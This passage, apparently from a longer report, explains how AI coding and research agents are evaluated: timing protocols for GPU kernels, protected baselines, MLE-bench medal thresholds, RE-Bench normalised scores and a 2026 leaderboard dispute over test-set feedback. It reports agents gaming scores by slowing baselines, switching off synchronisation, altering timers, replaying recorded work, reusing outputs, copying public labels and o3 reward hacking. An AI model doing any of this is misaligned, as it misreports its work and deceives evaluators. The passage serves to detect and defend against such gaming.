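A program whose files haven't changed can take 10 milliseconds today and 12 tomorrow. It should give nearly the same output both times, but its speed depends on the chip, the temperature, the clock speed, the software versions and whatever else is running. A stored time is therefore valid only for one machine in one state, and the harness usually has to rerun the baseline beside the candidate. It can then calculate

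speedup = median baseline time / median candidate time

If the baseline takes 10 ms and the candidate takes 8 ms, the speedup is 1.25. An agent that slows the baseline to 20 ms raises the speedup to 2.5, although the candidate is no faster.

An agent may be able to slow the baseline without editing its files. In KernelBench, the baseline for each GPU kernel is an ordinary PyTorch program. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* reports that candidates tried to change numerical settings that apply to the whole process, such as the precision of matrix multiplication. If the baseline then runs in the same process with a slower setting, the candidate looks faster. The paper's harness restores the original settings before it times the baseline and rejects candidates that change prohibited settings.

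The formula uses medians because an occasional interruption can distort a mean. Five runs of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 18 ms have a median of 8 ms and a mean of 10 ms. KernelBench originally used the mean because its times typically varied by less than 3%, but *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* switched to the median because times varied more in its long agent runs. But a median can hide a real problem, such as a candidate that is slow every fifth time, so the harness should also report the spread.

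### Stored times and reruns

Software updates can make a stored baseline time misleading within months. *CANN Bench* gives the example of an unchanged kernel that is twice as fast as last quarter's library but only 1.4 times as fast as the next version. The benchmark stores each baseline time with the version of Huawei's software that produced it, and its developers plan a tool for remeasuring the times after updates.

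*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) had the same problem when it compared its kernels with an archive from the Japanese start-up Sakana AI. The two projects used different versions of PyTorch and of NVIDIA's libraries, which can change which library kernels the PyTorch baseline calls and how fast they run. The paper compared the speedups that each project had measured over its own baseline, using different timers, and didn't rerun Sakana's kernels. Part of any difference could therefore come from the baselines or the timers.

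One advantage of a stored time is that the candidate can't slow it down. *SOL-ExecBench* prepares its reference timings separately from the process that runs the submission. This is reasonable for a benchmark that uses one type of GPU at a fixed clock speed. A harness that reruns the baseline can get similar protection by running it in its own process and making sure the candidate has left nothing running on the chip.

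### A timing protocol

A fair comparison gives both programs the same conditions and measures all the work each one does.

1. Reserve the machine and fix the chip's clock speed.
2. Run the baseline and the candidate in separate processes with the same numerical settings.
3. Run each program several times without recording the time.
4. Before each timed run, supply fresh inputs, wipe the output memory and clear the cache.
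5. Wait until the chip is idle, start the timer, run the program, wait until all its work is finished, and stop the timer.
6. Check the output that the timed run produced.
7. Alternate the order of the baseline and the candidate.
8. Repeat the whole measurement, and report the median and spread for both programs.

The untimed runs in step 3 are a warm-up. A program's first run often includes one-off work such as compiling code, and an idle chip may start at a lower clock speed. *CANN Bench* begins with heavy matrix calculations to bring Huawei's chip up to a steady speed. *SOL-ExecBench* locks NVIDIA's B200 at 1,500 MHz and does 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs in each of three trials.

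The main processor hands a task to the GPU and carries on without waiting for the result, so the timing code has to wait for the GPU to finish, which is called synchronisation. Suppose the handover takes 0.01 ms and the calculation takes 8 ms. A timer that stops after the handover would give the candidate a speedup of 1,000 over the 10 ms baseline. The harness has to control synchronisation itself, because a candidate that can switch it off, as o3's kernel did in METR's example, can inflate its own score.

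The cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If it isn't cleared between two identical runs, the second may be faster only because its inputs are already there. *SOL-ExecBench* overwrites a 256 MB block of memory before every timed run to remove the old data, and it copies the inputs to new addresses. An evaluator might reasonably skip clearing the cache if the kernel will normally receive data that another program has just used, but it needs to treat the baseline and the candidate the same way.

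Alternating the order reduces the effect of gradual changes, such as a chip that slows as it heats up. Suppose two equally fast programs start at 10.0 ms and each run takes 0.2 ms longer than the last.

| Order of runs | Baseline times | Candidate times | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, baseline, candidate, candidate | 10.0, 10.2 | 10.4, 10.6 | 0.4 ms |
| Baseline, candidate, baseline, candidate | 10.0, 10.4 | 10.2, 10.6 | 0.2 ms |
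| Baseline, candidate, candidate, baseline | 10.0, 10.6 | 10.2, 10.4 | 0 ms |

Simply taking turns still favours whichever program goes first, so the harness should reverse the order in every other pair.

Repeated runs show how small a speedup the harness can detect. If individual times vary by 3%, the standard error is about 0.4% for the average of 50 independent runs and about 0.6% for the ratio of two such averages. But runs in one session aren't fully independent, because they share a temperature and memory layout. A claimed speedup of 1.02 therefore needs support from several separate sessions.

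### How candidates hide work from the timer

NVIDIA's researchers learned which timing exploits to expect by running their own kernel-writing agents on *SOL-ExecBench*. Runtime checks and a language-model code reviewer flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. These were the four most common exploits.

| Exploit | Share of submissions | Why the candidate looks faster | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
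| Less precise arithmetic than the task requires | 6.4% | Each calculation takes less time. | Tighter limits on numerical error |
| Altered timing functions | 3.3% | The timer reports a false time. | Checking those functions before and after the run |
| Work on a separate GPU queue | 2.5% | The timer stops before the work ends. | Banning extra queues and waiting for all work |
| Reused outputs | 1.6% | The candidate calculates once and then returns a stored copy. | New input addresses and repeated checks on random inputs |

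The 14.5% includes only what the checks caught, so the true share could be higher. *SOL-ExecBench* allows lower precision if the inputs and outputs keep the required number format and the errors stay within tight limits, so using it isn't always cheating.

One submission used a GPU feature that records operations and replays them later. The calculation ran during the recording and filled the output with correct values, which passed the check. The timed replays did no work and finished almost instantly. Wiping the output before each timed run and checking it afterwards should catch this exploit, because an empty replay would leave the output blank.

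The researchers acknowledge that banning extra queues (called streams on NVIDIA's GPUs) may prevent candidates from fully reproducing the *SOL-ExecBench* baselines, because PyTorch's compiler helped to produce those baselines. A candidate may therefore have to do without a technique that the baseline uses. The researchers accept this because kernels for large language models usually gain little from multiple streams.

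*RealisticTritonBench*, which times a whole language model, avoids the problem because the measured interval includes work on any stream, thread or process. If a kernel returns before finishing its calculation, the model may continue with old or incomplete data, and its answers soon become wrong enough to fail the accuracy test.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known false speedups came from Sakana AI. In February 2025 the company announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that translates PyTorch operations into kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, and then repeatedly improves them. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The reported speedups for complete models were smaller, such as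 1.24 times for the image model EfficientNetB2. Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run.

Programmers outside the company soon tested the kernels. One kernel that was supposed to be 150 times faster than PyTorch ran three times slower. It passed the correctness check when the PyTorch program ran first but failed when the kernel ran first. Running PyTorch first had left the right answer in memory, as in the KernelBench exploit described earlier. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, also reports that a Twitter user discovered the system could avoid the correctness check through a memory exploit.

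Sakana confirmed the exploit in a statement that Halfacree quotes. The company apologised to readers and said that its system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, that it had since strengthened its evaluation, and that it was revising the paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, put the likely improvement "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would be a speedup of 1.1x to 2x.

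In September 2025 Sakana's researchers released a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests kernels with several input sizes and starting values and measures running time in more than one way (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The researchers also ran a newer version of their system on 200 of KernelBench's original tasks. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with known weaknesses.

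Cheating doesn't account for all of that fall, because some of the excluded tasks had weak baselines. One task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its main diagonal. The PyTorch baseline did the full multiplication, including the zeros. The agent's kernel scaled each row by one number and ran 51 times faster. Its answer was correct and the speedup was real, but a programmer could have made the same change in PyTorch. In its original announcement, Sakana reported a speedup of about 57 times for the same kind of operation.

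In another task, a late step applied softmax to a list with only one entry. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so the result was always 1, and the remaining steps only turned it into another fixed number. The kernel could therefore return a constant, and it was 124 times faster than a baseline that did all the unnecessary work. Freezing these baselines would not have fixed their faults.

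The 1.49 also depends on how strictly the researchers filtered the tasks. They excluded more than 80 of the 200, most of them because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the baseline inefficient. Lange and colleagues say that METR found problems in only about 40 KernelBench tasks. The researchers could have written and timed a faster baseline, which would be stronger evidence of inefficiency than a language model's opinion.

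Some kernels for simpler operations, including a common normalisation step, lost performance on input sizes that the system hadn't used while improving them. The kernels for part of an image model kept their advantage. An evaluator who wants a generally faster kernel should therefore fix a varied set of sizes in advance and hide some of them from the agent. *CANN Bench* has 20 public cases for each operation and plans to score submissions on 80 hidden ones as well.

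### KernelBench v0.1

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab revised KernelBench after researchers reported exploits and faulty tasks. Besides the do-nothing kernels mentioned earlier, the lab's list of common hacks includes kernels that run on one stream while the harness times another. Some candidates contain a real CUDA kernel but never call it.

Many of the original tasks were also too short to time well. Starting any GPU kernel takes a few microseconds, and dozens of tasks took little longer than that. Suppose starting a kernel takes 10 microseconds and its calculation takes 3. A candidate that does the calculation twice as fast reduces the total from 13 to 11.5 microseconds, a speedup of only 1.13. *KernelBench v0.1* resized the tasks in its two easier levels to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100 GPU. One simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

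The lab repaired tasks whose answers were constant or almost zero, and added an option to draw test inputs from several random distributions. It kept some of the redundant operations that METR had flagged, because similar code appears in real programs. Whether to keep them depends on the purpose of the test. Removing redundant work is a useful skill for an agent that maintains software, but it is weak evidence that the agent can write a good kernel.

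*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* is stricter. It excludes eight tasks in which algebra can remove most of the calculation, and three whose outputs are zero or too close to zero for the check to distinguish from zero. In one of the eight, the program multiplies an input by a large matrix and adds up the results. Adding up the matrix's rows first gives the same answer with a much smaller multiplication.

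The revised benchmark also recommends checking whether a claimed time is physically possible. A kernel can't finish sooner than the chip can do the arithmetic or move the data, so

minimum time = the larger of (operations / peak operations per second) and (bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

The lab works out the minimum running time for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The multiplication needs about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms. Moving about 96 MB of data at 3.35 TB a second takes 0.029 ms. The minimum is the larger of the two times, 0.138 ms. If the baseline took 0.2 ms, no kernel doing the same arithmetic could have a speedup above 1.45, so a claimed speedup of 100 would have to be false.

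This test is good at catching extreme claims but misses modest ones. In the earlier example, the agent slowed the baseline from 10 to 20 ms while the candidate still took 8 ms. If the chip's minimum were 4 ms, the candidate's 8 ms would look plausible, and the false speedup of 2.5 would pass.

### Scoring against a hardware limit

Two 2026 benchmarks, *SOL-ExecBench* and *CANN Bench*, build the hardware limit into the score. If B is the baseline's time, C the candidate's time and L the limit, both use

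score = (B − L) / ((C − L) + (B − L))

A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Very slow candidates score close to zero. The limit stays the same when the software changes, but the score still depends on the baseline. The next table shows this dependence for an 8 ms candidate and a 4 ms limit, and adds a simpler measure, L / C, that doesn't use a baseline.

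| Baseline | Baseline's time | Speedup | Score | Limit divided by candidate's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 ms | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Slowed by the agent | 20 ms | 2.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Faster after a library update | 7 ms | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

A hardware limit therefore doesn't remove the need to protect the baseline unless the evaluator drops the baseline from the score.

The best evidence for including the limit is that speedup is a poor measure of how much improvement remains possible. Across the workloads in *SOL-ExecBench*, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with distance from the limit (r = 0.10). A kernel could run 10 times faster than PyTorch and still take more than 10 times the theoretical minimum if the PyTorch program was very inefficient.

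The paper also tries to validate its score by showing that it correlates with the share of the gap between baseline and limit that a kernel closes (r = 0.98). This result is less informative because, if both measures use the same baseline, the score equals 1 / (2 − h), where h is the share closed, so a strong correlation follows from the definitions.

Calculating the limit can be difficult. *SOL-ExecBench* uses software to count the operations and data movements in a PyTorch program, and a language model helps with operations the software doesn't recognise. *CANN Bench* models six parts of Huawei's chip that can work at the same time. For each possible way of organising the calculation, it finds how long the slowest part would take, then uses the lowest of those times as the limit.

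A limit can also be wrong for a legitimate kernel that does less work than the original program. For a diagonal matrix of the same size as in the Stanford lab's example, a limit based on the full multiplication would be 0.138 ms. But a kernel that only scales the rows has to read one matrix and write another, a total of about 67 MB, which takes at least 0.020 ms. It could legitimately run nearly seven times as fast as the limit allows. NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge a related weakness in their software, which uses only the shapes of the inputs and can miss savings that depend on their values.

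*CANN Bench* claims that no real kernel can beat its calculated limit, but it still flags any that appears to. The possible causes it lists include a mistake in the limit, a gap in its model of the chip, and an exploit of the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* also treats an impossible time as a reason for review, which is better than automatically rejecting the candidate or giving it a perfect score.

The software baseline is more useful for deciding whether to replace existing software, because users gain nothing from a kernel that is close to the hardware limit but slower than the one they already have. The hardware limit is more useful for comparing results over several years and for estimating how much improvement is still possible. *SOL-ExecBench* records running times in milliseconds and calculates relative scores afterwards, so evaluators can recalculate old scores if they adopt a stronger baseline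 or correct a limit.

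## Fixed reference scores in MLE-bench and RE-Bench

Accuracy doesn't vary with the load on a machine the way running time does, so an evaluator can compare an agent's predictions with a score recorded years ago. The baseline is only a number, so the agent has no baseline program to slow down or degrade. Two benchmarks for research agents use recorded scores this way. MLE-bench compares agents' scores with those of human competitors, and RE-Bench places each result on a scale set by the scores of a starting solution and a reference solution.

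### From a predictions file to a medal

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) chose them from 5,673 completed competitions, leaving out any whose grading they couldn't replicate or whose data they couldn't split sensibly. They rated 22 of the 75 as low in complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding training time.

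Kaggle often keeps the test set secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually using 10% of it. The agent trains a model on the rest, predicts the answers for the new test examples and submits them in a CSV file. The grader computes the competition's metric and compares the result with a stored copy of the human leaderboard.

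Kaggle competitions can have two leaderboards. Competitors see the public one during the contest and sometimes overfit to it, so MLE-bench uses the private one. A score earns a medal if it would have ranked high enough among the human teams.

| Number of teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |
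| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |

A competition on New York taxi fares had 1,485 teams. The formula for gold gives 10 + 0.002 × 1,485 = 12.97, which the benchmark rounds down, so an agent has to match the 12th-place team to earn gold. The main result is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. In 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, earned medals in 16.9% of attempts. AIDE is a scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model) designed for Kaggle competitions.

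While working, the agent can ask a validation server whether its file is in the right format. The server runs the grader but withholds the score, so the agent can check as often as it likes. This is safe only if the error messages depend on the format and not on the answers.

The design fixes the test examples, the metric and the human scores, and the grader never has to run the agent's code. But a table of predictions doesn't show how the agent produced them. Chan and colleagues require predictions to come from a separate model, because the agent's language model might remember the answers from its training. They have GPT-4o read the agent's logs to check this. They also compare the agent's code with 50 leading public solutions to the same competition and disqualify an attempt that is more than 60% similar to any of them. Both checks look for cheating after the run, so they don't prevent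 it.

### Why an old threshold only roughly fits a new test set

The human teams earned their scores on the original test set, but the agent is tested on different examples. Suppose the bronze threshold is 90% accuracy and the new test set has 1,000 examples. A classifier with a long-run accuracy of 89% would reach the threshold on about one such test set in six, and one with 91% would miss it on about one in eight. If the new examples are slightly easier, so that the weaker classifier gets 90% of them right on average, its chance of a medal rises to about one half.

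These errors matter because the thresholds are often close together. *MLZero* (2025) lists the thresholds for part of the benchmark. In a competition to detect toxic comments, bronze requires 0.9864 and gold 0.9874. In a plant disease competition, bronze requires 0.9736 and gold 0.9784.

Chan and colleagues checked that each competition's example submission scored similarly on the old and new test sets. But an example submission usually contains placeholder predictions, such as the same value in every row. Similar scores are therefore evidence that the two sets have similar proportions of each label, but not that they are equally difficult for a good model. They expect agents' scores to be comparable with the human ones "especially on average", which is reasonable for the 75 competitions together but less so for any single medal.

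The benchmark's maintainers acknowledge that their script for the new split of a speech-recognition competition allows recordings of the same speaker in both the training and test sets. An agent's model can therefore be tested on voices it was trained on, which probably makes the new test easier.

Other differences make a medal harder to earn. The agent usually has only 90% of the training data that the human teams had. Luck also raises the thresholds, because a team that finished tenth out of a thousand probably did a little better on those particular test examples than it would on others. The same model might miss the threshold it set if it were scored on the new split.

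A medal also doesn't represent the same achievement in every competition, although Chan and colleagues chose Kaggle's rules to make medals comparable. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that a competition on detecting insults had only 50 teams, so the top five, or 10%, would win gold. In the taxi fare competition, only the top 0.8% would.

### A score between a start and a reference

RE-Bench gives partial credit instead of medals. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes it as a comparison of agents with human experts in seven open-ended research-engineering environments. A score on a scale between a starting solution and a reference solution has the general form

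normalised score = (s − start) / (reference − start)

where s is the agent's score. An agent that improves nothing gets 0, and one that matches the reference gets 1. The formula also works when lower is better. If a program starts at 100 seconds, the reference takes 60 and the agent's version takes 70, the result is −30 / −40, or 0.75.

Both fixed numbers affect the result as much as the agent's work does. The next table shows this for an agent that scores 0.76 each time.

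| Change | Start | Reference | Agent's score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Lower start | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Lower reference | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.60 |

An agent that could edit the file containing the reference score could therefore double its result. An evaluator can also inflate results by mistake. If the reference solution can reach 0.80 but its developers stopped at 0.70, every agent's score will be too high.

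A narrow gap between the start and reference scores also magnifies noise. If the agent's score has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the normalised score has a standard deviation of 0.05 when the gap is 0.20 and 0.10 when the gap is 0.10. Tasks with narrow gaps can therefore dominate the result when an evaluator averages several tasks. A task whose start and reference scores are equal has no normalised score.

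The choice of endpoints also determines how large a difference looks. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* gives the score for doing nothing, the perfect score and the gold threshold for each of its MLE-bench tasks. For AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For several other metrics, the paper measures the do-nothing score by running the competition's own grader on a trivial submission, such as one that predicts the average pixel value everywhere.

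In the toxic-comment competition, the median human team scored an AUC of 0.9808. An AUC of 0.985 becomes 0.97 on a scale from doing nothing to perfection, where the gold threshold is 0.975. On a scale from the human median to the gold threshold, it becomes 0.64. The wider scale is more stable because small errors hardly affect it, but it also makes good and excellent models look almost the same.

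*Identical Runs, Different Results* reports that RE-Bench combines repeated attempts by taking the best of k under different time budgets. This lets readers compare, for example, one eight-hour attempt with the best of eight one-hour attempts. But choosing the best attempt by its official score assumes that someone can recognise which one is best. Fixed reference scores don't protect the scoring program, and OpenAI's o3 reward hacked on RE-Bench tasks too.

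### What an agent gains from repeated test scores

An agent that sees its official score after every attempt can use the test set to choose what to submit. The chosen submission's score includes some luck, as when an agent keeps the best of many seeds. With 1,000 test images and 100 classifiers that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, luck would add about 3.2 points to the best score. Versions of one classifier usually fail on many of the same images, so the gain would be smaller. But in a competition on detecting eye disease, *MLZero*'s thresholds for bronze and gold are 0.016 apart, so even a small gain could change the medal.

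*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) distinguishes two ways of choosing which submission to report. Self-selection picks the submission with the best agent-reported validation score, and oracle selection picks the one with the best hidden test score. The paper reports self-selected results unless it says otherwise, which is the right default because someone using the agent on a new problem won't have the hidden scores.

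Even a yes-or-no answer about medals allows oracle selection, because an agent can keep submitting until the answer is yes. Chan and colleagues give a formula for how much this can help. If c of n runs on a competition earned a medal, the chance that a random selection of k runs includes at least one of them is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 2 medals in 16 runs, a single run has a 12.5% chance of a medal, and a set of eight has a 77% chance (1 − 3,003 / 12,870).

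Across the whole benchmark the effect is smaller, because many competitions are too hard for any of an agent's runs to win a medal. With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview's medal rate still roughly doubled, from 16.9% to 34.1%, without any change to the agent.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) classes this kind of feedback as a way of exposing hidden data. An agent that never opens the answer file can still infer something about the answers from repeated scores or error messages. File permissions can't prevent this if the grader itself returns the information.

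Agents also look for shortcuts when they can see a score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* summarises a study of 13 agents on 34 tasks, in which 403 runs raised a public score without improving a hidden one. In most of these runs, the agent copied the public labels into its predictions or trained on them. Stronger models did this more often, though an explicit instruction not to use the labels mostly stopped it.

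### The 2026 leaderboard dispute

MLE-bench's validation server hides the score from an agent only if the agent's developers use the server. The benchmark runs offline, so leaderboard entrants prepare the data and run the grader on their own machines. They therefore have the test answers and could pass the scores to their agents.

*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026), a GitHub submission from February 2026, reports a medal rate of about 63% for LoongFlow, an agent that repeatedly changes its solutions and builds on the best ones. Another GitHub user, AtrixTang, had read the code and objected that LoongFlow graded each new solution against the private answers and used the score to guide its search. AtrixTang said such a benchmark measures "search efficiency over a leaked answer key" and wanted a separate leaderboard for these entries.

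A third user, JunnHuo, replied that nobody could check whether entrants who hadn't published their code were doing the same, and suggested that the leaderboard label entries for open code and test-set feedback. AtrixTang answered that disclosing the method doesn't make it valid. joe-needham, a maintainer, said that entrants did not have to provide source code or full details of their method, but the leaderboard had a column showing whether the code was available. He accepted the submission on 20 February.

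The maintainers later moved LoongFlow to a separate table, together with Disarray, a closed-source agent whose developers had reported using test-set feedback. A GitHub user who then read the available code and papers for the other entries argued that this was inconsistent. The user named two agents that were still on the main leaderboard:

- **Famou-Agent** had three entries, including the leading one at 64.4%. The user reported that the only MLE-bench evaluator in its public code ranked solutions by their private test score and medal. Its developers had said that feedback came only from a separate validation set.
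- **KAPSO** had a medal rate of 50.7%. It stopped when the grader reported a medal, as its developers openly stated in their paper.

The evidence about KAPSO is stronger because it comes from the developers. Famou-Agent's public code doesn't prove how the submitted runs worked. BenMyoung, who was submitting a rival agent, wrote in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* that the leading entry linked to code for an earlier version. If that is right, the code can't settle the question either way.

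The GitHub user also argued that the policy penalized honest developers. Only 15 of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard had published complete code, and the maintainers treated the rest as compliant unless their developers said otherwise. Entries also differed in hardware, running time and access to outside knowledge, and the user saw no evidence that test-set feedback mattered more than these differences. The user proposed a single leaderboard with a column for each.

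The point about honesty is a good one, but Chan and colleagues had already provided some evidence on the relative effects by testing GPT-4o with AIDE under several conditions.

| Condition | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| 24 hours without a GPU | 9.1% |
| 24 hours with one GPU | 8.7% |
| 24 hours with two GPUs | 10.2% |
| 100 hours | 11.8% |
| Six 24-hour runs, counting a medal in any of them | 17.0% |

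Extra hardware made no clear difference, and quadrupling the time added about three points. Choosing the best of six runs by private score nearly doubled the rate. The six runs used 144 hours in total, so some of their advantage over the 100-hour run may come from the extra time or from starting over. GPT-4o also apparently didn't try to use the second GPU, and newer agents probably use hardware better. Still, these results are a reason to think that test-set feedback can matter more than a moderate increase in computing power.

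Hardware and test-set feedback also have different consequences. A faster GPU may help an agent train a better model, and that model will still be better on new data. Choosing a model by its test score can raise the result without improving the model. A column about hardware helps a reader interpret a result, but results obtained with test-set feedback measure something else, so a separate table is more appropriate for them.

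Neither solution works if nobody can verify what an agent saw. BenMyoung's submission for Cobra Agent, built by the company Dalpha, would have taken first place. Its code checked each file's format with the benchmark's full grading command, which returns the score and the medal thresholds, instead of the official validation server. Another user asked what the agent could see, because part of the software was private. The question would not have come up if the code had used the official server. BenMyoung answered that the software discarded the output and told the agent only whether the file was valid, but BenMyoung did not publish the private part.

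By late April the maintainers had announced a change to the submission process, and BenMyoung was waiting for the new criteria. In mid-May, warlockee (2026) wrote in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* that submissions had been on hold since a notice of 24 April. That entry opens with a declaration that the agent received no signals from the held-out test set. A declaration makes the rule clear and gives the maintainers grounds to remove an entry, but they still have to rely on the entrant's word.

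The organisers could instead run the grader themselves and keep the answers private, as Kaggle does during a live competition. Doing this securely for MLE-bench would be harder and would require new data, because many of its test examples come from public training data, where anyone can look up their labels.

### Scoring only after the system is frozen

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) separates the scores an agent uses to guide its work from the score used to evaluate it. One language model tries to improve the scaffold of a second model, and the second model itself stays fixed. The improving model can test each new version on 160 visible validation tasks and study the results in detail. When its budget runs out, the harness freezes the final version and scores it on 448 different tasks. The improving model gets no feedback from those tasks while it can still make changes.

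This changes the ranking. GLM-5.2 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 51.0 to 50.1 on one of the benchmark's measures, the best validation score so far, averaged over all rounds. On the held-out tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 46.3 to 43.5. GLM-5.2's score may have dropped more because it fitted its changes more closely to the visible tasks. Huang and colleagues also found that models often made harmful changes in later rounds, which would lower the final version's score but not the best score so far.

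*FML-bench* (2026), which compares strategies for research agents, deals with late mistakes by testing the version that did best in validation. This is usually better for finding the best program an agent produced. Testing the last version is reasonable if the aim is partly to see whether the agent stops at the right time.

*Evo-Bench* also has a start (a minimal scaffold) and a reference (a scaffold that people engineered), so its results can show how normalised scores behave in practice. The last column of the next table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's held-out scores, normalised with the earlier formula.

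| Tasks | Minimal scaffold | Human-engineered scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 0.94 |
| Office | 38.4 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 0.58 |
| General | 48.4 | 56.3 | 59.4 | 1.39 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 47.5 | 46.3 | 0.93 |

The 1.39 reflects a lead of only two tasks over the human engineers, with 38 passes against 36 on the 64 general tasks. The normalised score is high because the human-engineered scaffold passed only five more tasks than the minimal one. The 0.94 for search is much more reliable, since the two scaffolds are 35 points apart there.

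Freezing the scaffold before the final test doesn't remove every bias. To find tasks that a better scaffold could help with, Huang and colleagues ran 12 scaffolds on 2,329 candidate tasks and favoured those where better scaffolds scored higher. Four models had produced the scaffolds in earlier experiments, and three of them (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2) later took the top three places. They may be the strongest models, but the selection could also have favoured tasks that suit the kind of scaffold they write. Using scaffolds from models outside the ranking would have been safer.

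A frozen test set also becomes less useful each time developers see a result from it. If a team submits a system, reads its held-out score, improves the system and resubmits it, the team is selecting on the test set even though no agent ever saw a score. Limiting the number of submissions slows this down, and periodically replacing the held-out tasks provides a test set that no team has selected on yet.

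### When fixed thresholds age

A threshold is informative only if some agents pass it and others don't. *MLE-World* found that 12 of its 17 MLE-bench tasks never produced a gold medal and nine of those produced no medal, while one task with a small leaderboard produced more than half of the golds. An agent could improve substantially on the hard tasks without changing its medal rate. The paper therefore uses the percentage of human entries that a submission beats as its main measure.

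Some thresholds did little to separate submissions even when they were new. For a competition on recognising cacti in aerial photographs, *MLZero* lists 1.0000 as the threshold for bronze, silver and gold, and 0.9991 as the human median. Any model that earns a medal there gets gold, and a single error may leave it with no medal. Percentiles don't fix this, because a tiny change in score can move an agent past a large part of a crowded leaderboard.

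Other thresholds become meaningless when someone finds a flaw in the data. The maintainers' list of known problems includes a competition to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, in which one column of the data reveals the outcome. The gold threshold is 0.9791 and the silver threshold only 0.7648, which may mean that some human teams had already found the leak.

Human scores also depend on the tools available when they were set. Chan and colleagues note that agents often have newer technology than the people they compete with. If a better pretrained image model comes out, an agent that uses it in an ordinary way may earn a medal that would once have required an original idea. An evaluator could estimate this effect by running a simple solution with current models and counting the medals it earns.

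Medal rates have risen quickly. By February 2026 MLEvolve, an open-source agent, had reached 61.3% on the full benchmark and 80.3% on the 22 low-complexity competitions, although it started with a collection of model recommendations for the benchmark. One medal changes the rate on those 22 competitions by 4.5 points, so small differences near the top mean little.

The submission by warlockee shows how much the choice of tasks can change a score. It reports 20 medals in 22 competitions, or 90.9%, from a single run. It leaves out taxi fares, where warlockee says the grader reversed the direction of the score, and includes Spaceship Titanic, which is not on the benchmark's list of 22. On the official list, the result would be 19 medals, or 86.4%. Leaving out a faulty task can be justified, but then every entry has to leave it out.

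Repairing a benchmark therefore conflicts with keeping old results comparable. MLE-bench's maintainers have postponed several fixes because they would invalidate existing entries. They plan to release the fixes together in a second version, with a column showing which version each result used. Until then, they ask entrants to keep the faulty competitions in their overall scores. This keeps results comparable, but it also rewards agents that exploit known leaks.

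A new reference score can hide progress if readers compare normalised results across versions. With a starting score of 0.60 and a reference of 0.80, an agent that scores 0.76 gets a normalised score of 0.80. If the evaluator later raises the reference to 0.90, a better agent that scores 0.84 also gets a normalised score of 0.80. Recalculating the older result with the new reference lowers it to 0.53 and shows the improvement, but the evaluator can do this only if they kept the raw score.

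For MLE-bench, raw scores are enough to recalculate medals if only the medal thresholds change. If the maintainers correct the metric, they need the original prediction files to grade them again. A new train-test split takes more work because the old predictions are for the wrong examples, some of which may now be in the training set. The agents, or at least a few of them, then have to run again to show how the two versions compare.

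Even within one version, a shared threshold doesn't make all results comparable. *Praxist* (2026) reports its own runs on all 75 competitions, with the official grader and the same pool of hardware for every agent. The paper doesn't compare these results with the public leaderboard, where entries follow different conventions and report averages over several seeds.

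## Reference outputs and answers that the agent can read

An agent that can read a reference output can submit a copy of it, since the output is already a correct result. The protections against tampering don't prevent this, because copying leaves the reference file unchanged. A medal threshold is different because knowing it doesn't help an agent reach it.

CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, calls this kind of leakage "solution contamination". The agent solves the task with information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation the task imitates. This can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model, because the agent finds the answer during the run rather than in training.

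### The LLM Foundry task

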